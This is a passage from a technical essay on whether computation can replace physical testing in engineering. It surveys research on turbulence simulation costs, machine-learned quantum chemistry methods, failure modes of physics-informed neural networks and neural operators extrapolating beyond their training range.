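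Engineers rarely need to know about every eddy, though. They usually want the drag, the lift or the average pressure on a surface. They can compute the large eddies and use a formula for the small ones and for the layer next to the wall. Yang and Griffin estimate that the work for this method grows as Re^1.14, or about 14 times for each tenfold increase in the Reynolds number. Engineers can also average over all the eddies and compute only the mean flow. *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem* (Li, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) shows that for flow along a surface the work for this second method grows only with the logarithm of the Reynolds number. When that number rises from a million to a billion, the mesh has to grow by roughly half, whereas the work of capturing every eddy grows more than 500 million times.

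Averaging requires a formula for how the eddies affect the mean flow, and no single formula is right for every flow. The usual ones work well along a smooth surface but poorly where the air breaks away from it, as it does behind an exposed racing wheel.

Li and colleagues tried to improve one of these formulas with a small neural network. They trained it on a flow over a hill at a Reynolds number of 5,600, where detailed simulation is feasible, and compared its predictions with experiments at up to 37,000. The error stayed nearly constant. This successful extrapolation depended on constraining the network to follow the law of the wall, a well-established rule for how the average speed rises with distance from a surface. Without that constraint, the error grew with the Reynolds number, and the predicted region of separated flow became too short.

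The constants in the law of the wall come from experiments, so old measurements helped the network extrapolate. Li and colleagues call their result an existence proof and warn that flow at a higher Reynolds number may involve physics that the training flow lacked. There is also a large gap between Reynolds numbers of 37,000 and a billion.

### Chaos and irreducibility

Turbulence is also chaotic, like the weather, so measuring the starting state more precisely extends a prediction only slightly. If an error in predicting a car's wake grows tenfold every tenth of a second, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the prediction by only three tenths of a second.

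Chaos also affects physical tests. A second wind tunnel run would produce different eddies because nobody could start the air in exactly the same state. But two long runs would give nearly the same average drag, and so would two long simulations if their equations were accurate enough. Chaos is a more serious problem when the designer cares about a rare event, such as the strongest gust load in thirty years. Both simulations and tests may then have to run for a very long time to include one.

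In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that even when we know a system's rules completely, there is often no quicker way to find out what it will do than to work through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility and expects it to limit AI as much as people. To illustrate this, he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of patterns that a simple rule produces on a grid. The network continued the simple parts of the patterns correctly but usually got the details of the complicated parts wrong.

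One network's failure is weak evidence about what a much better reasoner could do. The wider argument rests on Wolfram's unproven principle that the computations in nature and in our machines are at most equally sophisticated. Even if he is right, engineers might not need physical tests. Wolfram says that irreducible systems always have some features that we can predict with limited effort. Average drag is often one of these features.

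Where there is no shortcut, a computer can still work through the steps. The designer then has to compare how long the computer and the real object would take. For turbulent air, a wind tunnel can easily be faster, since the air takes only a moment to pass the model.

### Learned approximations

Machine learning has improved the trade-off between speed and accuracy in quantum chemistry, and it has done so mostly without new measurements. Chemists often aim for an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy. Reaction rates show why. The rate depends on the energy barrier B between the starting materials and the products, roughly as

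e^(−B / RT)

where T is the absolute temperature and R the gas constant. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 5.

*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural network from Microsoft researchers that takes the place of the unknown term in DFT. They trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences between molecules or atoms in different states, which came from slower, more accurate calculations rather than new experiments. Its weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol on a standard collection of 55 test sets covering molecules without transition metals. The best conventional functional in the comparison has an error of 3.2 kcal/mol and takes several times longer to evaluate.

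For 183 small molecules whose electrons are fairly easy to describe, Skala predicts the energy needed to pull the atoms apart with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol. Its average error on 76 reaction barriers is larger, at 1.75 kcal/mol. An error of that size would make a predicted reaction rate at room temperature wrong by a factor of about 19.

Its main weakness is in materials where the slower methods also work poorly. Luise and colleagues had little training data on transition metals, which are important in many catalysts and magnets. They also say that scientific advances are needed to produce enough accurate data on strongly correlated systems, in which the electrons' motions depend closely on one another. An AI can generate its own training data only where it already has a reliable way to calculate the answers.

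*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) applied Skala to crystals, which were absent from its training data. For 15 materials, the calculated band gaps differed from experiment by 0.43 eV on average, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA. Skala did about as well as three widely used functionals that usually take much longer to run. Even so, if a material's true gap were 2.7 eV, a calculation that was 0.43 eV too low would predict that an LED made from it emits green light instead of blue.

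The test was also easier because the calculations used measured positions for the atoms. When Pototschnig and colleagues used Skala to calculate the spacing of the atoms in ten solids, every result was too small, by as much as about 3% for lithium chloride. Since the gap depends on the spacing, a prediction for a crystal that nobody has made could be less accurate than the average error of 0.43 eV suggests.

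Measurements have errors too. For boron arsenide, one of the 15 materials, Pototschnig and colleagues cite two reported gaps, 1.46 and 1.82 eV. These differ by about 25%, so nobody could use them to tell whether a calculation was within 1% of the true gap.

### Neural-network wavefunctions

Another approach returns to the wavefunction and represents it with a neural network, which takes far fewer numbers than the impossibly large table. The program can improve the network without a known right answer, because no trial wavefunction can have an average energy below the true lowest energy. It adjusts the network to lower the energy as far as it can.

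*Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to molecules with up to 12 atoms. Its best estimates, extrapolated from a series of increasingly large networks, came within 1 kilojoule per mole (about a quarter of a kcal/mol) of the reference values, a difference within the uncertainty of the experiments.

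They also studied cyclobutadiene, an unstable molecule with a rectangular ring of four carbon atoms. Its instability makes it hard to measure, and earlier experiments had shown only that the barrier between two of its forms was between 1.6 and 10 kcal/mol. The calculation gave 9.2 kcal/mol, and the best results from two other kinds of calculation agreed to within 0.3. In a case like this, a designer would do better to trust the calculation than the earlier measurements.

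The difficulty is size. Jiang and colleagues found that the computing time needed for chemical accuracy grows as about N^5.2. Benzene has 42 electrons, so a calculation with 1,000 electrons would take about 14 million times as long:

(1,000 / 42)^5.2 ≈ 14 million

Reusing what a network has learned from other molecules can reduce the computation needed for a new one. *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions* (Foster, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) describes Orbformer, a network first trained on 22,350 arrangements of atoms with up to 24 electrons. It learned from Schrödinger's equation alone, without energies from measurements or other calculations. After further training on each new problem, it could handle molecules with up to 106 electrons. For a well-known reaction between ethene and butadiene, its calculated energy barrier matched the measured one almost exactly.

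Orbformer also reached chemical accuracy on five molecules as a bond in each one broke, but the evidence for this is less independent. No measurements cover the whole process, so Foster and colleagues compared the results with more computationally demanding calculations that also used neural-network wavefunctions. They checked the energy difference between the start and end points against another method, and the two agreed to within 1 kcal/mol.

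The same idea may work for solids. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning will become the standard approach in quantum chemistry, describes work by Gerard and colleagues on crystals. They took a network trained on a small piece of a crystal and trained it further on a larger piece, which reduced the computation needed by a factor of 50, a large saving but far smaller than 14 million.

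Quantum computers might eventually do better. They store information in qubits, and describing the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so about 280 qubits could in principle represent the 10⁸⁴ values for table salt. But each reading of the qubits gives only one outcome, so the program has to make the energy show up in that outcome. Long calculations also need very low error rates, which means using many physical qubits to make each reliable one.

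Computer scientists have shown that, under a widely held assumption, even a perfect quantum computer could not quickly find the lowest energy of every possible system of interacting electrons. The materials that engineers use may be much easier to compute than the hardest cases, so a method that works for most of them is still possible.

### How much accuracy a designer needs

Even a rough calculation can greatly narrow a designer's choice of materials. Suppose 10,000 candidate crystals have band gaps spread evenly between 0 and 10 eV, and the designer wants one very close to 2.7 eV. A calculation that is always accurate to within 0.5 eV leaves about 1,000 candidates, and one accurate to within 0.05 eV leaves about 100. Better computation therefore removes most of the laboratory work, though the designer still has to make and measure a few crystals. Making them is usually the slow part, since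 measuring a gap can take only minutes.

The designer also needs to be able to tell how wrong a calculation is. With a neural-network wavefunction, a lower energy is always closer to the truth, and the designer can enlarge the network and watch the answer converge. These checks can provide much of the reassurance that would otherwise require a test. Skala has no comparable check, because running it for longer doesn't reduce the error in the functional. To check its result for a new kind of crystal, the designer needs either a measurement or a more accurate calculation, which may be too slow for more than a few atoms.

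## Physics-informed neural networks that converge to wrong answers

A program can score a physics-informed neural network (PINN) without knowing the correct answer, just as it can score a neural-network wavefunction. But for a PINN, a good score doesn't guarantee a good answer. Researchers have known this since at least 2021 and still disagree about the cause.

### How a PINN learns an equation

A PINN is one long formula for the whole solution of a PDE. Given a place x and a time t, it returns a value u. Its weights start out random, so its first answers are nonsense. But because it is a formula, a program can calculate its derivatives exactly, put them into the PDE and see how far the two sides are from balancing. The program does this at a set of chosen points, called collocation points, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total

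loss = equation error + starting error + boundary error

Each term is an average of squared errors. The last two measure how far the network's output is from the known starting state and the conditions at the edges. The program needs no mesh and no examples of right answers.

Researchers often test PINNs on the convection equation, which describes a pattern carried along at a constant speed β, like dye in a steady current:

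u_t + βu_x = 0

Here u_t is the rate of change in time and u_x is the slope in space. In the usual test, x runs from 0 to 2π, t runs from 0 to 1, and u starts as sin x. The boundary is periodic, so whatever leaves at one end comes back in at the other. The exact solution is sin(x − βt), which is the starting wave shifted by βt. At β = 50, the wave crosses the domain about eight times.

Now suppose the network answers u = 0 everywhere. Both derivatives are zero, so the equation holds exactly at every point. The two ends agree, so the boundary condition holds too. The only error is at the start, where the answer should have been sin x. The average of sin² x is ½, so the loss is 0.5 if the three terms have equal weight. Other wrong answers can score much worse:

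| Answer when β = 50 | Equation error | Starting error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x − 50t), the exact solution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sin(x − 49t), a wave 2% too slow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| sin(x − 40t), a wave 20% too slow | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| sin x, a wave that doesn't move | 1,250 | 0 | 1,250 |
| 0, no wave at all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network whose early outputs contain a slow wave can therefore greatly reduce its loss by flattening the wave, without getting the speed right. At β = 1, flattening the wave can lower the loss by much less, because a motionless wave has a loss of only 0.5. This probably helps explain why PINNs have more trouble with fast convection.

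### The failures reported in 2021

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained a network with four layers of 50 neurons on this problem. They used L-BFGS, an optimizer that takes the curvature of the loss into account, tried a wide range of learning rates, and averaged at least ten runs from different random weights. The network did well at low speeds, but the paper describes the error as almost 100% for β above 10, though its table gives 75% at β = 20, 90% at 30 and 96% at 40. An answer of zero everywhere has an error of 100% by the same measure.

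The networks had similar trouble with a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes something that spreads out while it multiplies. With both coefficients set to 5, the error was 93%. A solution that is zero everywhere also satisfies that equation.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues reduced the error in two ways without changing the size of the network. In the first, they trained the network at a low β, where it succeeds, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for a slightly higher β, and so on. This reduced the error at β = 30 from 90% to 2%. In the second, the network learned only a short stretch of time, and its answer at the end of that stretch became the starting state for the next. This reduced the error in the reaction-diffusion case from 93% to 2.4%. The original network must therefore have been large enough to represent accurate solutions. They concluded that the equation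 error makes the loss hard to minimize, and that the optimizer gets stuck.

Basir (2022), in *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*, also attributed the failure to training. A small network learned the solution of a convection-diffusion equation when trained on the exact values, but failed when trained on only the equation. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exact solution drops from 0.5 to almost −0.5 within a few millionths of the domain's width, while the 2,048 training points were about 500 millionths apart. Basir therefore gave the network the value −0.5 at practically every point inside the domain.

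Basir's other, more serious complaint is that the programmer has to decide how much weight to give each term of the loss without the usual way of checking that choice. Programmers normally test the network against known answers that it hadn't trained on, but someone solving a PDE has no such answers, because the network is supposed to find them.

### Too few digits

*FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much simpler cause, which is low numerical precision. Most neural networks use 32-bit numbers (FP32), which hold about seven significant digits. The common version of L-BFGS stops when its progress falls below one ten-millionth, which is about the smallest relative change that FP32 can register. If the loss stays almost flat for a long stretch on the way to the right answer, the optimizer may stop there as though it had finished. With 64-bit numbers (FP64), which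 hold about 16 digits, it can continue.

FP32 networks trained from 2,000 different random starts all failed on the convection equation. One argument is that if the right answer lay in a separate valley of the loss, some of the starts should have led there, but this isn't decisive because the valley might be tiny. A better experiment was to switch a failed network to FP64 and continue training. Its loss, already small, fell only a little further, but its error dropped steeply, so there was a downhill path from the wrong answer to the right one. At β = 50, networks that used FP64 from the beginning had an average error of 0.6%, against 69% for FP32, even though the failed networks had an average loss of only 0.013.

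He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, tested this remedy from five random starts and counted an error below 5% as a success. At β = 50, FP32 never succeeded and FP64 succeeded once, but FP64 reduced the errors more than these counts suggest. All five FP32 networks had errors of 80% or more, while four of the five FP64 networks had errors between 4.5% and 8%. The fifth had an error of 74%.

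He and Yuan also added a term to the loss that penalizes a network for making inconsistent predictions about the same moment. With that term, two of five starts succeeded in FP32 and three in FP64. Switching to FP64 reduced the error from 55% to 0.5% for one start but raised it from 5% to 129% for another. Their training schedule differed from that of Xu and colleagues, which may account for some of the disagreement, but higher precision clearly doesn't fix every network.

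### Overfitting to the chosen points

A network overfits when it learns its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. Instead of examples in the usual sense, a PINN has collocation points, the points where training enforces the equation. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) argue that a PINN can learn to satisfy the equation only at those points.

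The convection equation shows how. Let the wave move at the right speed while its height a(t) changes:

u = a(t) · sin(x − βt)

When we put this into the equation, everything cancels except

a′(t) · sin(x − βt)

where a′(t) is the rate at which the height changes. So the equation error is zero wherever the height is constant. Suppose the collocation points lie in 20 rows, about 0.05 apart in time. The network can start with the correct wave, let it collapse to nothing between the first row and the second, and answer zero from then on. The height is constant at every row, so the loss is exactly zero, although the answer is wrong for about 95% of the time. Averaged over the whole domain, the squared equation error would be at least 10, or twenty times that of the flat answer, but almost all of it lies in a gap where the program never looks.

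Andersen and Matsubara found the same kind of behaviour in real networks, though less clearly. They computed the loss at the training points and at 10,000 random points that the network hadn't trained on. In failed runs, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed high. The equation error dipped at the collocation points and rose between them. This check partly answers Basir, because the test loss can be computed from the equation without knowing the solution.

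Andersen and Matsubara then looked at the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string. Xu and colleagues had solved it in FP64 with a grid of 10,201 points. Andersen and Matsubara found that an FP64 network failed with only 144 points, as we would expect if the dense grid had been keeping the network's errors from going undetected.

Their remedy, which they call a double PINN, also penalizes the slope of the equation error. If r is the error at a collocation point, the loss there becomes

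r² + (λ/2) · |∇r|²

where ∇r measures how quickly r changes nearby and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can no longer score well by making r small at a point and letting it shoot up next to it. With this change, the network solved the wave equation on the grid of 144 points. In FP64, a double PINN solved the convection equation with an average error of about 0.0005%, using 800 points in all. Xu and colleagues had reached 0.6% with 10,403. Calculating the slopes roughly doubles the work of each training step, but fewer points and faster convergence can more than make up for it. The gain in accuracy may be partly due to longer training, since the double PINNs ran for up to a million steps and the figures for the other methods came from earlier papers.

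The penalty doesn't remove the problem in principle. He and Yuan cite a proof that, for any finite set of collocation points, infinitely many functions satisfy the equation at all of those points and almost nowhere else. A sharp enough change could still occur between the points undetected, but a network would have more trouble learning it.

Overfitting doesn't explain every failure either. For the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into regions with sharp borders, the training and test losses stayed close together and both stopped improving too early. FP64 fixed that without any penalty, so the optimizer was at fault in this case. The two explanations may also combine in the convection problem. On a dense grid, the network's errors can't go completely undetected, so the loss still slopes slightly down towards the right answer, and the optimizer may need FP64 to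 follow that slope.

### Solving one problem and extrapolating to others

None of these failures comes from extrapolation. The loss contains the value β = 50 and the points cover the whole range of x and t, but the network still gets the answer wrong.

Even when a standard PINN succeeds, it solves only the problem it was trained on. If β changes to 51, an engineer has to train it again, and comparing a hundred designs may take a hundred training runs. In *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs*, Cho, Jo and colleagues (2024) avoided this by making the coefficients an input to the network, alongside x and t. They trained one network on many coefficient values and compared it with standard PINNs trained separately for each value. For coefficients from 1 to 20, its average error was 4.6% for convection, against 20% for the standard PINNs, and 0.9% for a reaction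 equation, against 85%. For diffusion its error was still 37%, though the best alternative they tried had 64%. Other researchers combine PINNs with neural operators so that one network can also handle many starting states.

A network like this is trained on a range of coefficients, so it can extrapolate beyond that range. Cho and colleagues trained one on convection speeds up to 20, and it closely matched the exact solution at 30. They also trained a network on reaction rates from 1 to 10 and reported good results up to 15. That is an easier test, because the solution depends only on the rate multiplied by the time. At a rate of 10, any point that starts at 1% of the maximum has passed 99% by the end of the run, so a rate of 15 mostly adds a longer period at nearly 100%.

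Someone who has the equation can avoid extrapolating by retraining the network with reaction rates up to 15 included. They don't have to measure anything to do this, whereas a network trained on laboratory data would need new measurements.

### Checking the answer without a physical test

A low loss at the collocation points is poor evidence that a PINN is right. A low equation error everywhere can be very good evidence, depending on the equation. For convection, if the boundary condition holds exactly, the error in u at time t can't be larger than

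(largest starting error) + t × (largest equation error anywhere)

If both errors are below 0.001, the answer at t = 1 is within 0.002 of the exact solution. In a chaotic flow, this kind of bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

The problem has also occurred in a three-dimensional flow. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) describes a case it calls "residual hallucination," in which the equation error was small but the answer was far from the known solution.

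Choosing the network with the lowest equation error can make matters worse. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (Musah, 2026) compared networks built to obey a physical relationship with networks that were only penalized for breaking it. In one problem, which has the same form as steady heat flow, the relationship ties the flow at each point to the slope of the temperature. If a network can break this relationship, its flow can balance the heat sources even when its temperature doesn't match that flow. In 53 of 64 pairs, the network that broke the relationship had the lower equation error. The penalty was very weak, which makes the result less surprising, and a stronger one might have given a different count.

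Musah recommends first checking the relationship, the boundary values and a quantity that should add up to zero, then comparing equation errors only among networks that pass. None of these checks needs a known solution, but one kind of fault passed them all, a network's built-in preference for four whirlpools. When Musah deleted the force that was supposed to drive the flow, most of the whirlpools' strength remained. The results section puts the surviving share at 95% and the abstract at 97%, so the paper's numbers need some caution. Deleting the cause to see whether the effect disappears is a sound method, and it takes only another training run.

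Researchers found these faults, argued about them and repaired many of them without any physical tests. They compared the networks with exact solutions, changed the numerical precision, moved the points and trained again. An AI designer could do all of this, probably much faster than the five years it took people. It could also compare a PINN with a conventional solver, which solves the convection equation easily. The researchers' work is good evidence that reasoning and computation can deal with numerical error, even when the error doesn't show in the program's own score.

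The repairs can't correct the equation. A double PINN trained on the ASME beam with a rigid clamp would still miss the support's flexibility, even if its loss were nearly zero at both the training and test points.

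## Neural operators outside their training range

A neural operator can handle a whole family of problems after one round of training, unlike a standard PINN. It takes an input function, such as a map of where heat enters a metal plate, and returns a solution, such as the temperature at every point. Most neural operators learn from problems that a conventional solver has already solved, and many never use the underlying equation.

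Engineers want neural operators mainly for their speed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs*, a survey written largely by AI and checked by people, point out that a design with three settings and ten values for each needs 1,000 simulations. They say neural operators run 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If each simulation takes an hour, the job shrinks from six weeks to between 36 seconds and an hour, not counting training.

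### What the network learns

The steady flow of heat along a thin rod is a simple example. In suitable units, the heat supply f and the temperature u obey −u″ = f. If the heat supply is a wave, sin kx, the temperature is a wave of the same shape but a different height:

u = sin(kx) / k²

Shorter waves of heating produce smaller ripples in temperature, because heat has a shorter distance to flow from the hot parts to the cold ones. Any heat supply is a sum of such waves, so a network only has to learn one factor for each wavenumber k, which is 1 for the longest wave, then 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

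Suppose the training examples contain waves only up to k = 12. They give the network no information about k = 20, where the right factor is 1/400. If the network used the k = 12 factor of 1/144 there, its ripples would be 2.8 times too large. Someone who has the equation can calculate the factor for any k.

A Fourier neural operator (FNO) splits its input into waves, multiplies the longest ones by learned numbers and adds them up again. It combines the result with the output of a simpler calculation at each point, and repeats these steps through several layers.

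A DeepONet uses two networks. One reads the input function and produces a list of numbers b₁, b₂, and so on. The other reads a location y and produces a matching list t₁(y), t₂(y), and so on. The predicted solution at y is

b₁t₁(y) + b₂t₂(y) + …

A convolutional neural operator (CNO) slides small filters over the grid, so each point's new value depends on its neighbours. It does this at several resolutions to capture fine detail and broad patterns.

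### Stress tests on 750 networks

Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, tested all three types on five equations. Poisson's equation covers the steady heat flow described above, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe moving fluids. The nonlinear Schrödinger equation describes pulses of light in optical fibres, among other waves. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is a chaotic model of flame fronts. The Black–Scholes equation, which traders use to price options, is closely related to the equation for heat flow. Shikhman trained 50 networks of each type on each equation, or 750 in all. The training sets were small, with 128 to 512 solved examples each.

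Shikhman then changed the problems in five ways, though not every change applied to every equation:

- Coefficients moved beyond the training range, such as a lower viscosity for the fluid.
- Boundary conditions came from a new family. For options, this meant a new type of payoff at expiry.
- The grid became finer or coarser.
- The network predicted one short step in time, used its own answer as the next starting state, and continued for longer than in training. This is called a rollout.
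- The input contained small added errors.

During a rollout, a network can leave its training range even if the problem stays the same, because its own errors produce states unlike those it was trained on.

For each trained network, Shikhman calculated a degradation factor:

D = (largest error under the change) / (ordinary error)

The ordinary error is the error on new problems from within the training range. The averages over 50 networks include these:

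| Equation | Change | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | coefficients | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| Poisson | boundary conditions | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Poisson | grid | 18.42 | 1.88 | 1.05 |
| Poisson | errors in the input | 11.20 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger | coefficient | 3.87 | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger | grid | 1.02 | 0.99 | 2.20 |
| Navier–Stokes | viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
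| Navier–Stokes | long rollout | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.14 |
| Black–Scholes | type of payoff | 6.31 | 2.34 | 12.24 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | long rollout | 1.61 | 0.89 | 1.29 |

The average factor was below 2 in 40 of the study's 54 combinations of network type, equation and change, so the changes often did little harm. But the count depends on how far Shikhman moved each condition, and larger changes might have caused more failures.

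The FNO had the lowest ordinary error on all five equations, but by far the largest degradation factors on Poisson's equation. The CNO had the highest ordinary error on that equation but hardly got worse. Shikhman suggests that the FNO's long waves suit the smooth solutions of Poisson's equation, while the CNO's local filters cope better with fine detail, but adds that such explanations are "not formal causal proofs".

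Part of the reversal may arise because a small ordinary error inflates the factor. Adding 5 percentage points to an error of 0.5% multiplies it by 11, but adding the same amount to an error of 20% multiplies it by only 1.25. The FNO would still be more accurate on the new grid if its ordinary error were less than about a seventeenth of the CNO's. The factor is more useful for showing how much an ordinary test can understate the error in new conditions than for comparing the networks' accuracy. An engineer who saw only the FNO's ordinary error on Poisson's equation might expect a similar error on the new grid and get one 18 times as large.

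Networks of the same design also differed from one another. Across 50 CNOs, the factor for new payoffs averaged 12.24, with a standard deviation of 7.8. An engineer who trains one network and tests it only within the training range can't tell whether it is one of the better ones.

### Errors that feed on themselves

Long rollouts of the Navier–Stokes equations more than tripled the error of all three types. Shikhman proves a simple limit on how such errors can grow. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and one step of the network can stretch the difference between two states by at most a factor L. After m steps, the error is at most

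ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1))

When a neural operator simulates a fluid step by step, the flow carries each small error along and the next step builds on it. If each step adds an error of at most 0.1% and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the total error after 50 steps is at most about 1% when L is 0.9, 5% when L is 1, and 116% when L is 1.1. The actual error may be much smaller, but a network that is very accurate over one step can become useless after fifty.

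Chaos makes some of this growth unavoidable even for a conventional solver, but the rollout factors were smaller for the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation than for Navier–Stokes. The degradation factor also doesn't measure whether averages such as drag stayed accurate after the detailed predictions became inaccurate.

### Rough inputs

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, explain some of these failures by looking at the waves in the input. They built a network for Poisson's equation that learns a single formula h(λ) for the factor, where λ plays the role of k² in the rod. They measure error by the slope of the solution. Its square is then a sum with one term for each wave:

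λ · (1/λ − h(λ))² · (strength of the wave in the input)²

The middle part depends only on how well the network learned the factor, and the last part depends only on the input. The network's factor for short waves can be badly wrong without anyone noticing until an input contains such waves.

Dong and Cheng trained the network on waves with wavenumbers up to 12 and tested it on inputs with wavenumbers up to 28. The error correlated at 0.94 with the strength of the waves beyond the training range, but at only 0.31 with a prediction based on the network's errors within that range. A designer could therefore spot a risky input without knowing the right answer, by measuring how much of the input lies outside the training range.

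They also report a perfect correlation between the actual error and another predictor when all the waves are inside the training range. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the predictor is mathematically the same as the error for such inputs. Calculating the predictor also requires the true factor 1/λ, and anyone who knows that can solve the equation directly. The other types of neural operator have no simple formula like h(λ), so it isn't clear how well the method would work for them.

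Other studies found a similar pattern in ordinary neural operators. *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023) describes networks whose error grew on inputs rougher than those in training but not on smoother ones. In *One Operator to Rule Them All* (2026), the error rose steadily as Shikhman added shorter waves to the boundary conditions. It also rose smoothly as the average boundary value moved away from the training range.

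Roughness doesn't explain all of the error outside the training range. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) tests an FNO on a simplified model of nerve impulses. Raising the diffusion coefficients 50–60% above the training range multiplied one of the errors by 51, while lowering them below the range multiplied it by only about 10, even though more diffusion normally makes a pattern smoother. Changing two other coefficients made little difference. The 51-fold increase took the error from 0.07% to 3.4%, which is still good enough for many designs.

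No single type of network is always the safest choice. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) deals with flexible robot arms that bend when a motor pulls on tendons. As the designs moved up to 20% beyond the training range, the DeepONets' errors grew faster than the FNOs', the opposite of what Shikhman found for Poisson's equation. Oddly, the networks did slightly better on designs just outside the range than on those inside it.

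### Adapting a network with the known equation

All these networks had to extrapolate how a solution would change in new conditions, although the researchers knew the equation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) presents NOVA, a method that uses the equation. NOVA first trains a convolutional network on solved examples. For each new problem, it keeps every layer fixed except the last, which it recalculates so that the solution fits the known PDE, boundary conditions and starting state as closely as possible.

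This is fairly easy because the answer is a weighted sum of patterns produced by the earlier layers. The program chooses the weights θ to minimize

|Aθ − b|² + λ|θ|²

Here A describes what the PDE and the other conditions do to each pattern, and b contains the known sources, boundary values and starting state. The last term discourages very large weights, and λ is now just a chosen constant. If the PDE is nonlinear, the program repeats the calculation. In effect, training supplies a set of useful patterns, and a small conventional solver combines them.

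Wei and colleagues tested NOVA on a pair of equations for chemicals that react and spread. The training examples began from random patterns, and the new problems began from regular geometric shapes. They compared it with an FNO and a U-Net, a common type of convolutional network, both trained only on examples:

| Network | Ordinary error | Error on new shapes |
|---|---|---|
| NOVA | 0.0029 | 0.0046 |
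| FNO | 0.0081 | 0.79 |
| U-Net | 0.061 | 0.35 |

On the new shapes, NOVA's error was 1.8% of the size of the true solution, while the FNO's was 310%, about three times the error of predicting zero everywhere.

Nearly all of NOVA's advantage came from the equation. When Wei and colleagues trained the same network on examples alone, for a hundred times as many rounds, its error on the new shapes was 0.31. They had also searched 200 network designs for the one that adapted best, but this mattered much less. Two other designs from the search had errors of 0.0060 and 0.0092 after adaptation.

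NOVA did less well in some other tests. In one version of a heat problem, its error rose tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.030. Wei and colleagues also trained it on flow through 45 small channel layouts with one to three inlets, then tested it on layouts with four. Its typical error rose from 0.044 to 0.095, while a U-Net's rose from 0.21 to 0.51. However, NOVA's largest error at any point was 1.9, on a scale where the fluid enters at speed 1. An engineer who relied on the typical error could badly misjudge the highest speed or pressure in a device.

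Even so, NOVA was accurate enough to improve designs. Wei and colleagues used it to guide an AI that generates channel layouts. The pressure needed to push fluid through the channels, calculated with a conventional solver, fell by about 15% on average over ten designs. Guidance from the U-Net brought no significant improvement.

### Starting from an imperfect guess

A neural operator can be useful even when its prediction is poor. Mousavi, Kadeethum and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor*, use one to start a PINN near the right answer. They train the operator on a range of conditions and extrapolate it to a new one, in several stages if the new condition is far from that range. A fresh PINN then learns from both the PDE and the operator's prediction. The weight on the prediction falls to zero before training ends, so the PINN can correct the operator's errors.

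One of their tests uses a steady form of the Allen–Cahn equation:

∇²u + λ(u − u³) = 0

Here u must be zero at the edges of a rectangle, and λ is a coefficient in the equation. Zero everywhere is always a solution. Above λ ≈ 10.97, there is also a solution with a single hump. At λ = 12.5, an ordinary PINN returned the zero solution in all five runs. The operator, trained on values of λ from 35 to 80, got the hump's shape roughly right but overestimated its height. Its error was 78% according to the paper's summary of results, or 68% according to the text. Starting from this guess, the PINN reached an average error of 0.4%.

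The zero answer satisfies its equation exactly, unlike the failed PINN solutions to the convection equation. The hump is preferable because the zero state is unstable. In the time-dependent version of the equation, a small hump initially grows at a rate of λ − 10.97, or about 1.5 per unit of time. A designer could work this out without a physical test.

Mousavi and colleagues also tried a harder problem, flow in a square box whose lid slides sideways. The operator's training range went up to a Reynolds number of 800, and the target was 3,200. Its training included eight conventional solutions.

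| Method | Error in the flow | Equation error |
|---|---|---|
| PINN alone | 98% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PINN with the operator's direct guess | 73% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PINN with a guess extrapolated in stages | 6.6% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The equation error was small in all three cases, so it gave little warning that two of the answers were wrong. The operator helped but was not essential, because another group's larger PINN had reached 4.2% error without one. The reference solution came from a conventional solver in 1982.

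### The solver as the standard of truth

Shikhman, Wei and colleagues, and Mousavi and colleagues all tested their networks against numerical or exact solutions of the equations rather than measurements. Their results show how well a network reproduces a solver's results, and an engineer can often fix a poor match by running the solver in the new conditions and retraining the network. An 18-fold increase in error on Poisson's equation is a good reason not to trust the FNO in those conditions, but it is weak evidence that an AI designer would need a laboratory.

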